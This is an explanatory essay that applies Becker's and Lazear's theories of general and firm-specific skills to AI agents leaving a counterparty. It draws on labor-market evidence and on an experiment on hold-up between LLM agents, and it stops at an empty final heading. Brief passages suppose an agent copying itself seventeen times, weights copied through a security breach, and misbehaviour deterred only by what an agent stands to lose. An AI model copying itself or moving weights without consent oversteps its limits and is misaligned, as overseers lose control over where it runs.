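# General and relationship-specific capability: what an AI agent takes with it when it leaves

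## The parts of an AI agent and what it means for one to leave

An AI agent's general capability is worth as much to many other parties as to the one it works for now, while its relationship-specific capability is worth more with that party than with any other. The difference becomes apparent when the agent leaves one party to work for another. The economist Gary Becker drew a similar distinction for the training of human workers. It is harder to apply to AI agents because they consist of separable parts, different people hold those parts, and some of them can be in two places at once.

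*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. An agent's counterparty is the organization or other agent it works for or trades with. An agent departs when it stops working with one counterparty and then works for another or on its own account.

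### One agent, five parts

An agent at an imaginary company has handled supplier invoices for six months. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes a product that does this kind of work. The agent monitors a mailbox, picks up each PDF that arrives, has the amounts and line items extracted, identifies the supplier, proposes a ledger account for each line and drafts a purchase invoice for an employee to check. If it cannot identify the supplier, it stops and asks.

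All of this depends on a base model, the general-purpose model an agent runs on before any specialization. Models differ mainly in their weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model computes its answers. The base model's weights enable the invoice agent to read a badly scanned table, follow an email in Portuguese and notice that a total does not add up. Thousands of other agents may be using the same weights at the same time.

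Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights for a task, a field or a user. Engineers often leave the base model's weights alone and train a small set of added ones on top, called an adapter. The adapter holds the specialization and works with only one base model. Suppose the agent's vendor trained an adapter on several thousand of the company's old invoices and the accounts its bookkeepers chose for them. The agent now sorts most invoice lines the way those bookkeepers would, without looking anything up.

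An agent also has a memory, which consists of the notes, records and reusable procedures that it stores outside its weights and reads in later tasks. It needs one because the model retains nothing between runs. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that anyone can reset an agent by starting it again from the same instructions and files, and that without those files it starts from nothing. The invoice agent's notes record that one haulier puts its fuel surcharge on a separate line, that the company books such surcharges as transport, not energy, and that the plant manager answers queries the same day while head office takes a week. Those notes are all that remains of the six months, apart from whatever went into the adapter or the company's own records.

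Tool software connects the model to the world. It sends text to the model, carries out the actions the model requests (such as opening a PDF or searching the supplier list) and selects which stored notes the model sees at each step. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, attributes capability to the model, action to tools and continuity to memory.

The last part is the agent's permissions and data access, which consist of the account it logs in with and its rights to read the mailbox, the supplier list and the ledger. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the product has its own user identity, and the customer's administrators define what it can read and change.

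Engineers call everything around the model the "harness", and *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) gives a finer division into eight components, including planning, memory, tools and permissions, but leaves out the weights and the outside environment. A coarser list is enough for discussing an agent's departure, because it only needs to separate the parts that have different holders.

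The base model is only part of the agent, because the harness also affects how well the agent works. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of mobile programming tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 2% of 50 tasks with one harness and 12% with another. That test did not equalize the computing power each harness used, so the harness may account for only part of the gap. A tighter comparison held the model and the tasks fixed and changed only a package of harness settings, and complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. A model moved without its harness may therefore do noticeably worse work, at least until somebody builds it a new one.

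### Who holds each part

| Part | Usual holder | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The developer that trained it and rents out access | Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run |
| Adapter | Whoever runs the base model, usually for the customer or vendor that paid for the training | With an open-weight base model, whoever trained the adapter can keep the file |
| Memory | The customer, or the platform that runs the agent for the customer | A personal agent, which may keep its notes on its owner's device |
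| Tool software | The vendor of the agent product | Open-source tool software |
| Permissions and data access | The customer | Outside services, such as a bank or a supplier's portal, which grant their own access |

The base model is the best documented of these. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all relied on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini). Apart from the frontier laboratories and some Chinese developers, the companies selling agents rent the model. Most of the tool software is proprietary too, with 23 of the 30 products fully closed. Staufer and colleagues write that on the business platforms in the index, the finished agent is a joint product of the platform and the customer, and that neither fully controls or can see into the other's contribution. If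 that is right, no single party could move the whole invoice agent, even if it wanted to.

An agent's memory can be stored in different places. *MalTool* (2026), a paper on malicious tools, describes a common arrangement in which the agent's memory and its user's passwords are both stored in the file system of the user's device. In the workplace, memory tends to be stored on a company platform. OpenAI (2026), announcing its Frontier platform for business agents, advertises agents that build memories from past interactions and improve over time, each with its own identity and explicit permissions.

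Sometimes the agent has hardly any memory of its own. Microsoft says that its invoice agent makes better account suggestions as a company's transaction history grows, and that companies with a short history get fewer suggestions. It also says that it does not use customers' data to train its models. After six months, the agent would be much more useful to the company, but almost all of the improvement would come from the longer transaction history in the company's own books.

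Crimmins, in *The enterprise agent portability problem is coming*, describes the same tendency from the human employee's side. Workplace agents learn how a lawyer or a compliance officer approaches decisions, and when that person changes jobs, the system stays with the employer. This is an opinion piece about people leaving, with no data on how often this happens. But an organization would keep a departing agent's accumulated know-how in the same way, since whoever hosts the system keeps whatever it has stored.

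### Three ways of leaving

By far the most common departure is redeployment, in which the same model is used elsewhere. The company cancels its contract, the vendor closes the account, and the base model continues to serve other customers. If neither the memory nor the adapter is transferred, the next customer gets what any new customer gets. Transferring the memory requires the right to copy its files and software in the new deployment that can use them.

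The software half of that is getting easier. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding agents and found that OpenAI's Codex now includes an importer for sessions and settings from Anthropic's Claude Code. A user who switches this way keeps the records and replaces the model, so the agent's memory stays when the model leaves.

An agent working for itself could also change clients, as a freelance bookkeeper might. This is still mostly hypothetical. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that would pay for their own operation, breaking even when expected revenue covers the cost of model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It notes that today's agents typically depend on computing power and tools that a human operator provides. Some of the payment technology already exists. Base, a blockchain network, now lets agents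 receive, transfer and spend funds, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base* (2026).

A few small public trials suggest that earning the money is harder. In Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, a human opened the accounts and gave an AI operator a prepaid card with $100 on it. The business had no revenue by the end of day two, about what one would expect of any business that new. A longer record is samiopenlife's *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, a post by an agent whose title gives the result. *Can an AI agent pay for itself* (2026), a Manifund application, also reports a negative result and warns that one agent run by one person cannot show whether agents in general can earn their keep. The same caution applies to the other two, since all three are hobby-scale trials of particular agents. Models are also improving fast enough that the results could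 be out of date within months.

The remaining possibility is that someone copies the weights to another host's machines and runs the model there. This is routine for open-weight models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can recall such a model after its release. Copying a closed model's weights requires the developer's consent or a breach of its security, so an agent may not always take its reasoning ability with it. Moving the tool software is a much smaller step. OpenAI lets customers run Frontier agents on local machines, in a company's own cloud or on OpenAI's servers, but an agent that moves between them can keep calling the same model in the same place.

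People decide almost all of this today. A customer cancels, an engineer copies a file, or a developer withdraws a model. Administrators can switch off Microsoft's invoice agent at any time. For now, an agent's "leaving" is mostly shorthand for people moving some of its parts.

That shorthand hides a difficulty that doesn't arise when a person leaves a job. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a Claude agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and they ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. Similarly, in the invoice example, if a second company starts using the same base model with a copy of the notes while the first company keeps both, there may be no good answer to whether the agent has left. It is more useful to say which parts moved, which stayed and which now exist twice.

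### Why leaving matters

What an agent would lose by leaving matters because a valuable relationship can act as a hostage. An agent that would lose much has a reason to keep its side of a bargain, since cheating might end the relationship. An agent that would lose nothing has no such reason, though training, monitoring or the law may still restrain it. Arbel and colleagues argue similarly that a competent agent will refrain from harmful conduct if the legal penalty would set back its own goals more than the conduct advances them. Extending their argument from fines to lost business is a small inference. Their condition that the penalty must fall on the agent that misbehaved still applies, so a model that starts afresh elsewhere, with no stake in what happened before, would not be deterred. If the company drops its invoice agent and spends a month correcting the replacement's mistakes, the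 company bears the loss of output. The agent itself has a reason to behave only if it would lose some of its own payoff, meaning something that counts toward the goals it acts on.

The loss from leaving is the value of staying minus the outside value, which is what the agent can produce or earn in its best alternative. If the invoice agent drafts 95 of every 100 invoices correctly for its present company and would draft 80 correctly at the next one, its loss from leaving, measured in output, is 15 correct drafts per 100 invoices.

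The size of that number depends on what loses value elsewhere and on which of its parts the agent can take. A part can be easy to take and still have no value elsewhere. Anyone with access could copy the note about the haulier's fuel surcharge in a second, but it is useless to a company that never hires that haulier. The ledger, with years of prices from every supplier, would be worth a good deal to a competitor, but it stays behind when the agent leaves.

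## Becker's distinction between general and specific training

Whether a skill is useful elsewhere also affects who will pay for the training. *Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) works out this connection for on-the-job training. Training is general if it makes a worker more productive at many firms besides the one that provides it. A machinist who learned the trade in the army, for example, can use it in a steel mill or an aircraft factory. Perfectly general training raises a worker's output by the same amount everywhere. Training is specific if it raises output more at the firm that provides it than at other firms, and completely specific if it raises output only at that firm.

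Becker treats most training as the sum of a completely general part and a completely specific part. A course that adds 20 to a worker's output at the current firm and 12 elsewhere would be 12 parts general and 8 parts specific. His examples of specific investment also include the time new employees spend learning how the organization works, the money the firm spends on interviews and reference checks, and the effort managers put into finding out what each person is good at. These investments lose their value when the person leaves, though the managers' findings do so only if the firm can keep them from rivals.

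### Who pays for training

Becker starts with a competitive labor market. Without training, a firm pays each worker what the worker produces, because a firm that paid less would lose the worker to a rival. With training, the firm has to break even over the whole employment instead of in each period:

MP′ + G = W + C

Here MP′ is what the worker could have produced during the training period without training, and W is the wage in that period. C is the full cost of training, including the output lost while the worker learns. G is the firm's return, the amount by which the worker's later output exceeds their later wages, discounted to the present.

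If the training is perfectly general, G is zero. The trained worker could now produce more at any firm, so rivals bid the wage up to the new level of output and leave no surplus for the firm that did the training. A firm will therefore provide general training only if somebody else bears the cost. That leaves

W = MP′ − C

The worker pays by accepting a low wage during training and recovers the money through higher wages afterwards.

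Suppose a worker produces output worth 100 per period. Training costs 60 in the first period and adds 20 to output in each of three later periods, and there is no discounting. If the training is perfectly general, the worker earns 40 during training and 120 in each later period, so the higher later wages repay the 60 given up during training. The firm breaks even in every period, so it loses nothing if the worker leaves.

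Some economists before Becker expected firms to provide too little general training because rivals would poach the trained workers. Acemoglu associates this view with Arthur Pigou in *Labor Economics, 14.661. Lectures 7-9* (2024) and explains that it overlooked the worker's own incentive to invest. Readers still asked why a firm would provide training on which it earns nothing. Becker replied in the later book version, *Investment in Human Capital* (1994), that a firm has reason to provide it whenever trainees will pay at least what it costs.

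The United States military, by contrast, bore much of the cost of training and then paid skilled people less than civilian employers would. It recruited for skilled jobs fairly easily but had trouble keeping people, especially those whose skills were useful in civilian work. When Becker wrote, well over 90% of the country's commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces.

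### Why worker and firm share the cost of specific training

Completely specific training does not change what other firms would pay, so in the example the worker's best wage elsewhere is still 100 after the training. Whoever bears the cost of 60 takes a risk. If the firm bears all of it, it pays a wage of 100 throughout and counts on a surplus of 20 in each later period. But the worker gains nothing by staying and might leave for an offer of 101. If the worker bears all of it, earning 40 and then 120, the firm gains nothing by keeping the worker, and a dismissed worker would lose whatever remained of the investment.

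Becker reasons from here to a shared cost. A firm that has paid for training can reduce quits by offering more than the market wage afterwards. Too many people then want the job, because it comes with a premium that they have not paid for. The firm can correct this by lowering the wage during training, which shifts part of the cost to the worker. Let *a* be the firm's share of the return. In equilibrium the total return equals the total cost, so G = *a*C and

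W = MP′ − (1 − *a*)C

The worker pays the fraction 1 − *a* of the cost and later receives the same fraction of the return. The split depends partly on how strongly quits respond to wages and dismissals respond to profits. With equal shares, the worker earns 70 during training and 110 afterwards. The firm loses 30 in the first period and recovers 10 in each of the next three.

| Training and who pays | Wage during training | Later wage | Later wage elsewhere | Output lost per period if the worker leaves | Worker's own loss | Firm's loss |
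|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, worker pays | 40 | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specific, firm pays (*a* = 1) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Specific, equal shares (*a* = ½) | 70 | 110 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Specific, worker pays (*a* = 0) | 40 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

When a worker with completely specific training leaves, output falls by 20 each period, regardless of who paid for the training. But the worker has a reason to stay only if they receive some of that 20. If the firm keeps the whole return, the worker loses nothing by leaving, even if the new skills are useless elsewhere. Judging whether the prospect of losing a job would keep a worker honest therefore requires knowing how the return is split, as well as how specific the skill is.

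Sharing also makes separations rarer. If a rival offers 105, a worker on equal shares stays because they already earn 110, while a worker whose firm paid for all the training earns 100 and leaves, even though they would have produced 120 by staying. Firms also have more reason to keep specifically trained workers when demand falls. If the worker's output is then worth only 112, the firm still gets 2 more than the 110 it pays under equal shares. At 108, it might keep the worker through a short slump, since a worker it lays off may take another job and never come back. It would dismiss a generally trained worker on a wage of 120 much sooner, at least if wages were slow to adjust. Becker concludes that quits and dismissals should both be least common among workers with the most specific training.

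Alfred Marshall had described such a worker decades earlier, in a passage that Becker quotes. A head clerk knows the people and affairs of one business, and rival firms would sometimes pay a high price for that knowledge. When the knowledge is useless to them, the clerk's departure might cost his employer several times his salary, while he could probably not earn half that salary elsewhere. Marshall thought the clerk and his employer would settle his pay by bargaining, and that theory could not determine the result. Becker answers that Marshall overlooked turnover, since a firm that pays the clerk less is more likely to lose him.

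The shared arrangement depends on a promise about later wages. Once the worker has accepted 70 during training, the firm could abandon the agreed 110 and offer 100, which is all the worker can get elsewhere. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Acemoglu shows that if the firm sets the wage after the investment, a worker who foresees this will not invest in specific skills at all. Hashimoto and Yu (1980), in *Specific Capital, Employment Contracts, and Wage Rigidity*, argue that both sides therefore have an incentive to fix future wages in advance, even though those wages may not match the worker's later productivity. A firm can also build a reputation for not exploiting workers who have invested, or commit to higher pay for the jobs into which it promotes skilled workers.

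Becker's 1962 paper contains little data, and later evidence for specific skills is suggestive. Acemoglu reports Robert Topel's estimate that ten years with the same employer raise wages by about 25%, beyond the effect of general work experience. The estimate could be too high if, for example, the workers who gain most from staying change jobs least. Displaced workers typically earned about $1,500 less (in 1987 dollars) even three years after losing their jobs, but some may simply have lost unusually well-paid union jobs. Acemoglu considers the two findings together consistent with firm-specific skills being important.

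The theory has a gap too. In a working paper for the Centre for Economic Policy Research, Margaret Stevens finds that the standard model does not predict that wages rise with time at a firm. She offers two other models in which sharing does arise, because one side knows something the other does not. Becker's account of sharing is therefore better read as plausible than as proven. The arithmetic in the table holds either way, because it takes the split as given and only works out what follows.

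### How the market makes a skill specific

Becker notes that the effect of training on a worker's value elsewhere depends on market conditions as well as on the training. In an isolated town with one employer, all training is specific, because there is nowhere else to use it. Agreements between firms not to hire each other's workers can have the same effect within an industry. An effective long-term contract can too, because it keeps the worker from taking even a perfectly general skill to another employer while it lasts. Firms that face constant raiding by competitors have fewer specific investments available to them.

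Some training falls between general and specific. French legal training is useful to many employers in France and to few in the United States. A French lawyer may earn less than an American one and still be right to stay, because moving would mean learning English and American law. An AI agent that had learned the quirks of one accounting program would similarly be valuable to any company that ran the program and to hardly anyone else. Edward Lazear later proposed that a specific skill is an unusual mix of general ones.

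Market conditions also help explain an apparent exception to Becker's result. German employers pay a substantial part of the cost of apprenticeships, even though other firms could use much of what the apprentices learn. Acemoglu attributes this to the present employer knowing more than other employers about how able a worker is. Other employers offer less to everyone on the job market because they cannot tell who is able, so training raises their offers by less than it is worth. If training adds 20 to output everywhere but raises outside offers by only 12, the present employer and the worker have 8 to divide between them, and the employer may be willing to pay for some training.

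German apprentices who left their firms for military service provide a test. Other employers could see that they had not left because of poor performance. The apprentices who left were less able on average than those who stayed, yet they earned more afterwards, as the explanation implies. Customers are probably less uncertain about the ability of an agent's base model, because they can try the same model themselves. They would find it harder to judge what an agent had learned during six months inside another company.

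### Applying the terms to an AI agent

The closest counterpart to general training is pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, which gives a base model most of its knowledge and language ability. The developer pays for it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers and an estimated $5.93 billion or more on training, research and internal use. The figures do not list pretraining separately.

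Investors and lenders supply some of the money for training, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Customers also help fund training through the prices they pay. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in that half-year came from usage-based charges.

This fits Becker's result for general training if the developer takes the worker's place. In Becker's account, trainees pay for general training because the skill automatically belongs to them and they can sell it to any employer. A developer that keeps its model's weights can likewise rent the model to anyone. A single customer has little reason to finance a better base model that its competitors could rent the next day at the same price. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (2026) makes the comparison with education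 directly, in an economic model where firms, not the agents, decide how much to spend on the agents' education.

Unlike a trained machinist, who can fill only one job at a time, a trained AI model can work for thousands of customers at once. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats AI training as a fixed cost, after which the model can be deployed at a fairly stable cost per unit of work. The developer can therefore recover the training expense from all its customers. A customer that drops one agent can also hire another with the same general ability, so neither side loses any general capability.

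Adapting an agent to one firm is the counterpart of specific training. For the invoice agent, somebody has to connect the mailbox and the ledger, train the adapter on old invoices and correct the early mistakes. Unlike Becker's C, the cost of this work need not include much lost output, because engineers can fine-tune one copy of the model while another keeps working. It still includes computing and the engineers' time.

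The customer, the vendor or both may pay for this work. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, model a similar division of labor. A generalist firm and a specialist firm first agree how to split the revenue, then the generalist builds a model and the specialist adapts it to a field. In their example, the generalist brings performance to 21 and the specialist raises it to 25. Revenue is also 25, and an 80/20 split gives the generalist 20 and the specialist 5. They find that the two firms can agree to share revenue even when one has much higher costs than the other. The paper is theoretical and has no data on who pays in practice. It also concerns adaptation to a whole field, which may be useful to many customers. But it fits today's agents in that the bargain is between two companies and the model is what they invest in.

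Hold-up also arises between companies. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (Xie, 2026) models outside developers who build workflows and tool connections for agents on someone else's platform. The platform's owner can raise fees once the work is done, so developers who expect this invest less. Xie notes that a promise never to change the fees would be a clumsy remedy, since some changes are reasonable, such as those that follow a rise in computing costs.

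AI agents that make such investment decisions appear very alert to hold-up. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play buyers and sellers. A seller could spend $8,000 to adapt a piece of equipment for one buyer, which raised its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000 but didn't make it more useful to anyone else. No seller adapted the equipment when the buyer could name the price afterwards, but sellers adapted it in all 288 games where the contract let the buyer purchase at $15,000 or not at all.

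Another contract gave the buyer the same option but also let it ignore the option and make a lower offer. In an earlier laboratory experiment with people, this weaker contract had raised investment from 41.5% of pairs to 67.2%. Among the AI agents, investment stayed at zero. The sellers' caution was justified, because buyers who were told that a seller had already adapted the equipment offered at most $1,000 for it. Each game was played only once, so the experiment did not test whether reputation or the hope of repeat business would help. Still, an informal understanding about sharing future gains, which often works between a firm and its employee, may have little effect between agents like these unless a contract makes it binding.

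Becker's model fits AI agents least well on wages, because an agent ordinarily receives none. Suppose that adapting the invoice agent costs 60 and adds 20 to its output in each of three later periods, and that the customer and the vendor split both equally. If the customer cancels after the adaptation, each company loses 10 per period, half of the lost output. The agent loses no pay, could not have accepted a lower wage to help finance the adaptation, and needs no premium to keep it from quitting. Its position matches the row of the table in which the firm pays for everything and the worker loses nothing by leaving.

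An agent that kept its own earnings, like the self-funding agents that Qu and colleagues describe, would be much closer to Becker's worker. It could invest in learning one client's business and would lose the return if the client left.

An agent without earnings might still act to avoid somebody else's loss. The sellers in the experiment by Yao and colleagues had no money of their own at stake. They were instructed to maximize their company's profit, and they refused investments that would have cost it money. Removing this instruction did not change how often they invested, either with no contract or with either version of the option. The vendor's loss of 10 a period could give the invoice agent a reason to keep the customer satisfied if the agent acts for its vendor in the same way, but not if it acts only for the customer.

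## Specific skill as an unusual mix of general skills

Becker's account depends on skills that are worth more at one firm than elsewhere. In *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, Lazear (2003) complains that economists struggle to name any that matter much. They cite knowing where the restrooms are, knowing whom to ask to get something done, or handling equipment that no other firm owns. An economics professor learns some things that are useful at only one university, but learns far more economics from seminars, papers and colleagues. Yet in many wage studies, an extra year with the same employer adds nearly as much to pay as an extra year of general work experience. The examples economists give are too minor to explain an effect that large.

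Lazear argues that the skills a job requires can all be general while their mix is unusual. His example is a small Silicon Valley start-up that sells tax-optimization software, whose managers need to know some tax law, economics and Java. Many firms use each of these skills, but hardly any other firm needs all three in the same proportions. A manager who leaves will probably end up in a job that uses their tax law and economics but little of their Java, or their tax law and Java but not their economics.

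### The loss from moving

The model has two skills, A and B. A worker who has both can earn this much at firm *i*:

y*i* = λ*i*A + (1 − λ*i*)B

Here λ*i* is the weight the firm puts on skill A, a number between 0 and 1. If the worker moves from firm 1 to firm 2, the loss is what they would have earned by staying minus what they earn after the move:

[λ1A + (1 − λ1)B] − [λ2A + (1 − λ2)B] = (λ1 − λ2)(A − B)

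The loss is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero. A move causes no loss if the two firms weight the skills the same way, or if the worker is equally good at both skills, however much the firms differ.

A worker with A = 100 and B = 20 is worth 84 at a firm that puts a weight of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B. At a firm that puts a weight of 0.3 on A and 0.7 on B, the same worker is worth 44, a loss of 40. If a second offer arrives from a firm with a weight of 0.6 on A, the worker is worth 68 there and loses only 16. A worker with 60 of each skill is worth 60 at every firm, whatever its weights.

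| Firm | Weight on A | Worth of a worker with A = 100, B = 20 | Loss from moving there | Worth of a worker with A = 60, B = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present firm | 0.8 | 84 | | 60 |
| First offer | 0.3 | 44 | 40 | 60 |
| Second offer | 0.6 | 68 | 16 | 60 |

These losses are the worker's own, because Lazear's A and B include only the part of each skill's value that the worker receives. If the firm also keeps a share, the lost output is larger.

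A move can also raise a worker's value. A firm with a weight of 0.9 would value the first worker at 92, 8 more than the present firm does. In Lazear's model, workers who leave lose on average because chance decides where they land, and a worker who has trained for a firm with unusual weights will usually land at one that suits them less.

### Why a worker who expects to stay specializes

Suppose the two workers in the table paid the same for their skills, and the only alternative employer is the one with a weight of 0.3. Let *p* be the chance of staying. The worker with the lopsided mix then earns 84*p* + 44(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than the 60 earned by the worker with the balanced mix if *p* is above 0.4. Someone who is fairly sure of staying therefore does better on average by specializing, but their earnings will fall by 40 if the job ends.

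In the full model, the worker can acquire any amount of each skill, and more costs more. The best amount of A satisfies

C_A = *p*λ1 + (1 − *p*)λ̄

where C_A is the cost of acquiring a little more of A, and λ̄ is the average weight on A in the market. A matching condition holds for B. In effect, the worker trains for a blend of the present firm and the average firm, and the present firm counts for more as *p* rises. A worker who is almost certain to leave trains for the market instead. Lazear points out that losing the job is then good luck, because most other firms will make better use of what the worker knows.

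The same reasoning explains why skills become more lopsided over time, because someone who has lasted a year has fewer chances to lose the job before the training pays off than a new employee does. It also explains why a firm might pay for courses in tax or Java that look entirely general. A worker who can't expect another employer to need the same combination won't pay the full cost.

Lazear ran simulations to see whether the model could produce effects as large as those in wage data. With a 90% chance of staying and weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, the wage gain from staying with the firm was 0.3 times the gain from general experience. The ratio reached 0.9 only when every firm used just one of the two skills. It's hard to believe that real firms differ so much. The tax start-up's neighbors, for example, would still pay for at least some of what its managers know.

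### Thick and thin markets

How specific a skill is depends partly on who else is hiring. The second offer reduced the loss from 40 to 16, although nothing about the worker or the present firm had changed. Lazear calls a market thick if searching is easy, so that a worker gets many offers, and if firms weight skills similarly, so that a typical offer resembles the old job. Becker's isolated town with one employer is the thinnest market possible.

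A thick market also makes specializing safer. If the offer at 0.6 is always available, the lopsided worker gets 68 even after leaving, more than the balanced worker's 60, so the lopsided mix is the better choice at any *p*. Workers in thick markets therefore train more closely for their current firm and still lose less when they leave it.

Having more employers to choose from would not help someone whose knowledge is specific in the older sense. Knowing who approves expenses at one firm is useless at every other firm. Lazear treats such knowledge as a special case, a skill that has a positive weight at one firm and zero at all the rest. He accepts that it exists but denies that it could account for much of anyone's pay. If unusual mixes are what matter, people should lose less by changing jobs in thick markets, whereas if local knowledge matters more, they should lose something even when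 they move to a nearly identical job.

### What people lose when they change jobs

Most of the evidence comes from wages, which measure the worker's payoff rather than output. Acemoglu's figure of about 25% for ten years with one employer comes from Topel's *Specific Capital, Mobility, and Wages* (1991), which follows the same people over time. Topel meant it as a lower bound. The figure estimates how much a typical American man would lose in wages if his job ended for reasons unrelated to him.

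Altonji and Shakotko (1987), in *Do Wages Rise with Job Seniority?*, had found a much smaller effect. Long service and high pay can go together without one causing the other, since able workers tend to keep their jobs and people stay in jobs that suit them. Altonji and Shakotko therefore used the difference between a worker's length of service at a given time and that worker's average for the same job, which cannot reflect fixed qualities of the worker or the match. Their preferred estimate is that ten years in a job raises wages by about 7%. They attribute most wage growth over a career to general experience and to "job shopping", or changing jobs until one finds a job that pays well.

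Altonji and Williams (2005), in *Do Wages Rise with Job Seniority? A Reassessment*, explain why the two results differ. Topel matched wages with length of service from a different year, used a second survey to remove the general trend in wages, and used a different estimator. Using the data behind both studies, Altonji and Williams estimate that ten years of service raises wages by about 12%, and they think even that is probably too high because of how all three studies measured wages. A figure of around 10% or less seems safer than 25%. If so, most of what a worker's pay reflects keeps its value when the worker changes employers.

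The lower figure also weakens the case for Lazear's model. He built it to explain why staying with one firm pays so well, and if staying pays only modestly, ordinary local knowledge might be enough to explain it. Pay may also rise with length of service because employers hold back some of it as an incentive, or because senior staff bargain better. Lazear suggests looking at what happens when an employee dies unexpectedly. The firm is worse off if the employee had specific skills and was earning less than they produced, and better off if the employee was overpaid.

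*Industry-Specific Capital and the Wage Profile* (Parent, 2000) is more favorable to Lazear. Using two American surveys, Parent found that the return to staying with one employer almost disappears after accounting for a worker's total experience in the industry, though results varied by occupation. Much of the skill that looked specific to a firm was apparently portable to its competitors. This would be expected if firms in an industry weight skills similarly, but also if each industry has its own body of knowledge. The result is therefore stronger evidence against purely firm-specific skills than for any particular theory of skill mixes.

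*How general is human capital?* (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2010) comes closest to testing the weights themselves. It treats each occupation as a mix of tasks that other occupations also use, in different proportions. Gathmann and Schönberg took surveys of which of 19 tasks German employees performed, such as repairing, cleaning, teaching and planning, and calculated how far apart the task mixes of 64 occupations were. Printers and paper makers had almost identical mixes, while the move between the most distant occupations in the data was between banker and unskilled construction worker. They then compared these distances with the job histories and wages of more than 100,000 workers between 1975 and 2001.

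People moved to similar occupations far more often than chance would predict, and the occupations they moved between became more similar as they gained experience. In their 2008 draft, Gathmann and Schönberg estimate how much lower a university graduate's wage would be if a plant closure ended their job after ten years in an occupation. It would be 12.3% lower if they found work in a similar occupation and 30.1% lower if they had to take a distant one. These estimates are based on average returns to each kind of experience and leave out the loss of a job that suited the person particularly well, so the true losses are probably higher.

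So skills are portable to the extent that the next job uses the same tasks. Gathmann and Schönberg conclude that losing a job costs more where the labor market is thin, as Lazear would expect, but they infer this from the distances between occupations rather than by comparing thick and thin markets directly. Because the study covers changes of occupation, it can't show what an accountant loses by doing the same accounting for another employer.

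Wall Street stock analysts come closer to that case. When they change banks, they usually stay in New York and keep covering the same industry for the same institutional investors. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Stars had to appear in the annual rankings of *Institutional Investor* magazine, which asks money managers to score analysts on things like earnings estimates, stock selection and written reports. In the year after a move, 46% of the stars did poorly, and performance fell by about 20% on average. Paul Mlotok, who covered international oil stocks, dropped from first to third when he left Salomon Brothers for Morgan Stanley.

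*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) reports that the decline lasted at least five years on average, but its size and length depended on the move. Analysts who went to a bank with weaker capabilities, or who went alone, fared worst. Those who moved between comparable banks did worse for two years and then recovered. Those who moved to a stronger bank, or brought colleagues along, showed no significant decline.

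Lazear's model does not easily explain the two bad years. The market for these analysts was about as thick as markets get, and the new job was nearly the same as the old one, so the model predicts almost no loss. The analysts probably had to learn the local knowledge that Lazear thought too minor to matter, such as the new bank's procedures, its people and whom to ask for what. The contrast between strong and weak banks is harder to interpret. Lazear predicts larger losses on leaving a large firm and smaller ones on joining one, because a large firm has more kinds of jobs and can match a person's skills more closely. But the analysts may instead have done worse because they lacked the old bank's resources. One who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information that an assistant at Merrill would have found in under an hour.

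These numbers may somewhat overstate the losses. They come from an opinion poll of clients, who may partly be rating the bank. Anyone at the top of a ranking is also more likely to fall than to rise, although the comparison with stars who stayed should remove some of this effect. The losses were also far from universal. Groysberg (2011), in *Transferable skills?*, notes that female stars often kept performing well after a move, which he attributes partly to their relying less on internal networks that men often dominated. Analysts who moved therefore seem to have kept the use of what they knew about an industry and its investors, but lost the support of their old bank.

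Heart surgeons who operate at several hospitals allow a comparison in which nobody has to leave a job. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2006) studied such surgeons, who worked in Pennsylvania according to the Financial Express, as an example of freelancers. The surgeon leads the operating team, while the nurses, technicians and anesthesiologist usually belong to one hospital. Because the same surgeon works with different teams and equipment in the same year, the researchers could separate the surgeon's skill, the hospital's quality, and how well the two work together.

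Surgeons' results at a hospital improved with the number of operations they had recently performed there, but not significantly with the number they had performed at other hospitals. Healthcare Economist (2009) quotes the tentative explanation that surgeons become familiar with the assets of a particular hospital. The study measured the benefit of recent practice, not of the years of training that let a surgeon operate anywhere, so it doesn't show that surgical skill isn't portable. But the last bit of improvement appears to depend largely on the particular combination of surgeon and hospital. Similarly, when an AI agent serves several companies at once, its hundredth task for one of them may do little to improve its work for the others.

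### An agent trained in tax, Java and insurance rules

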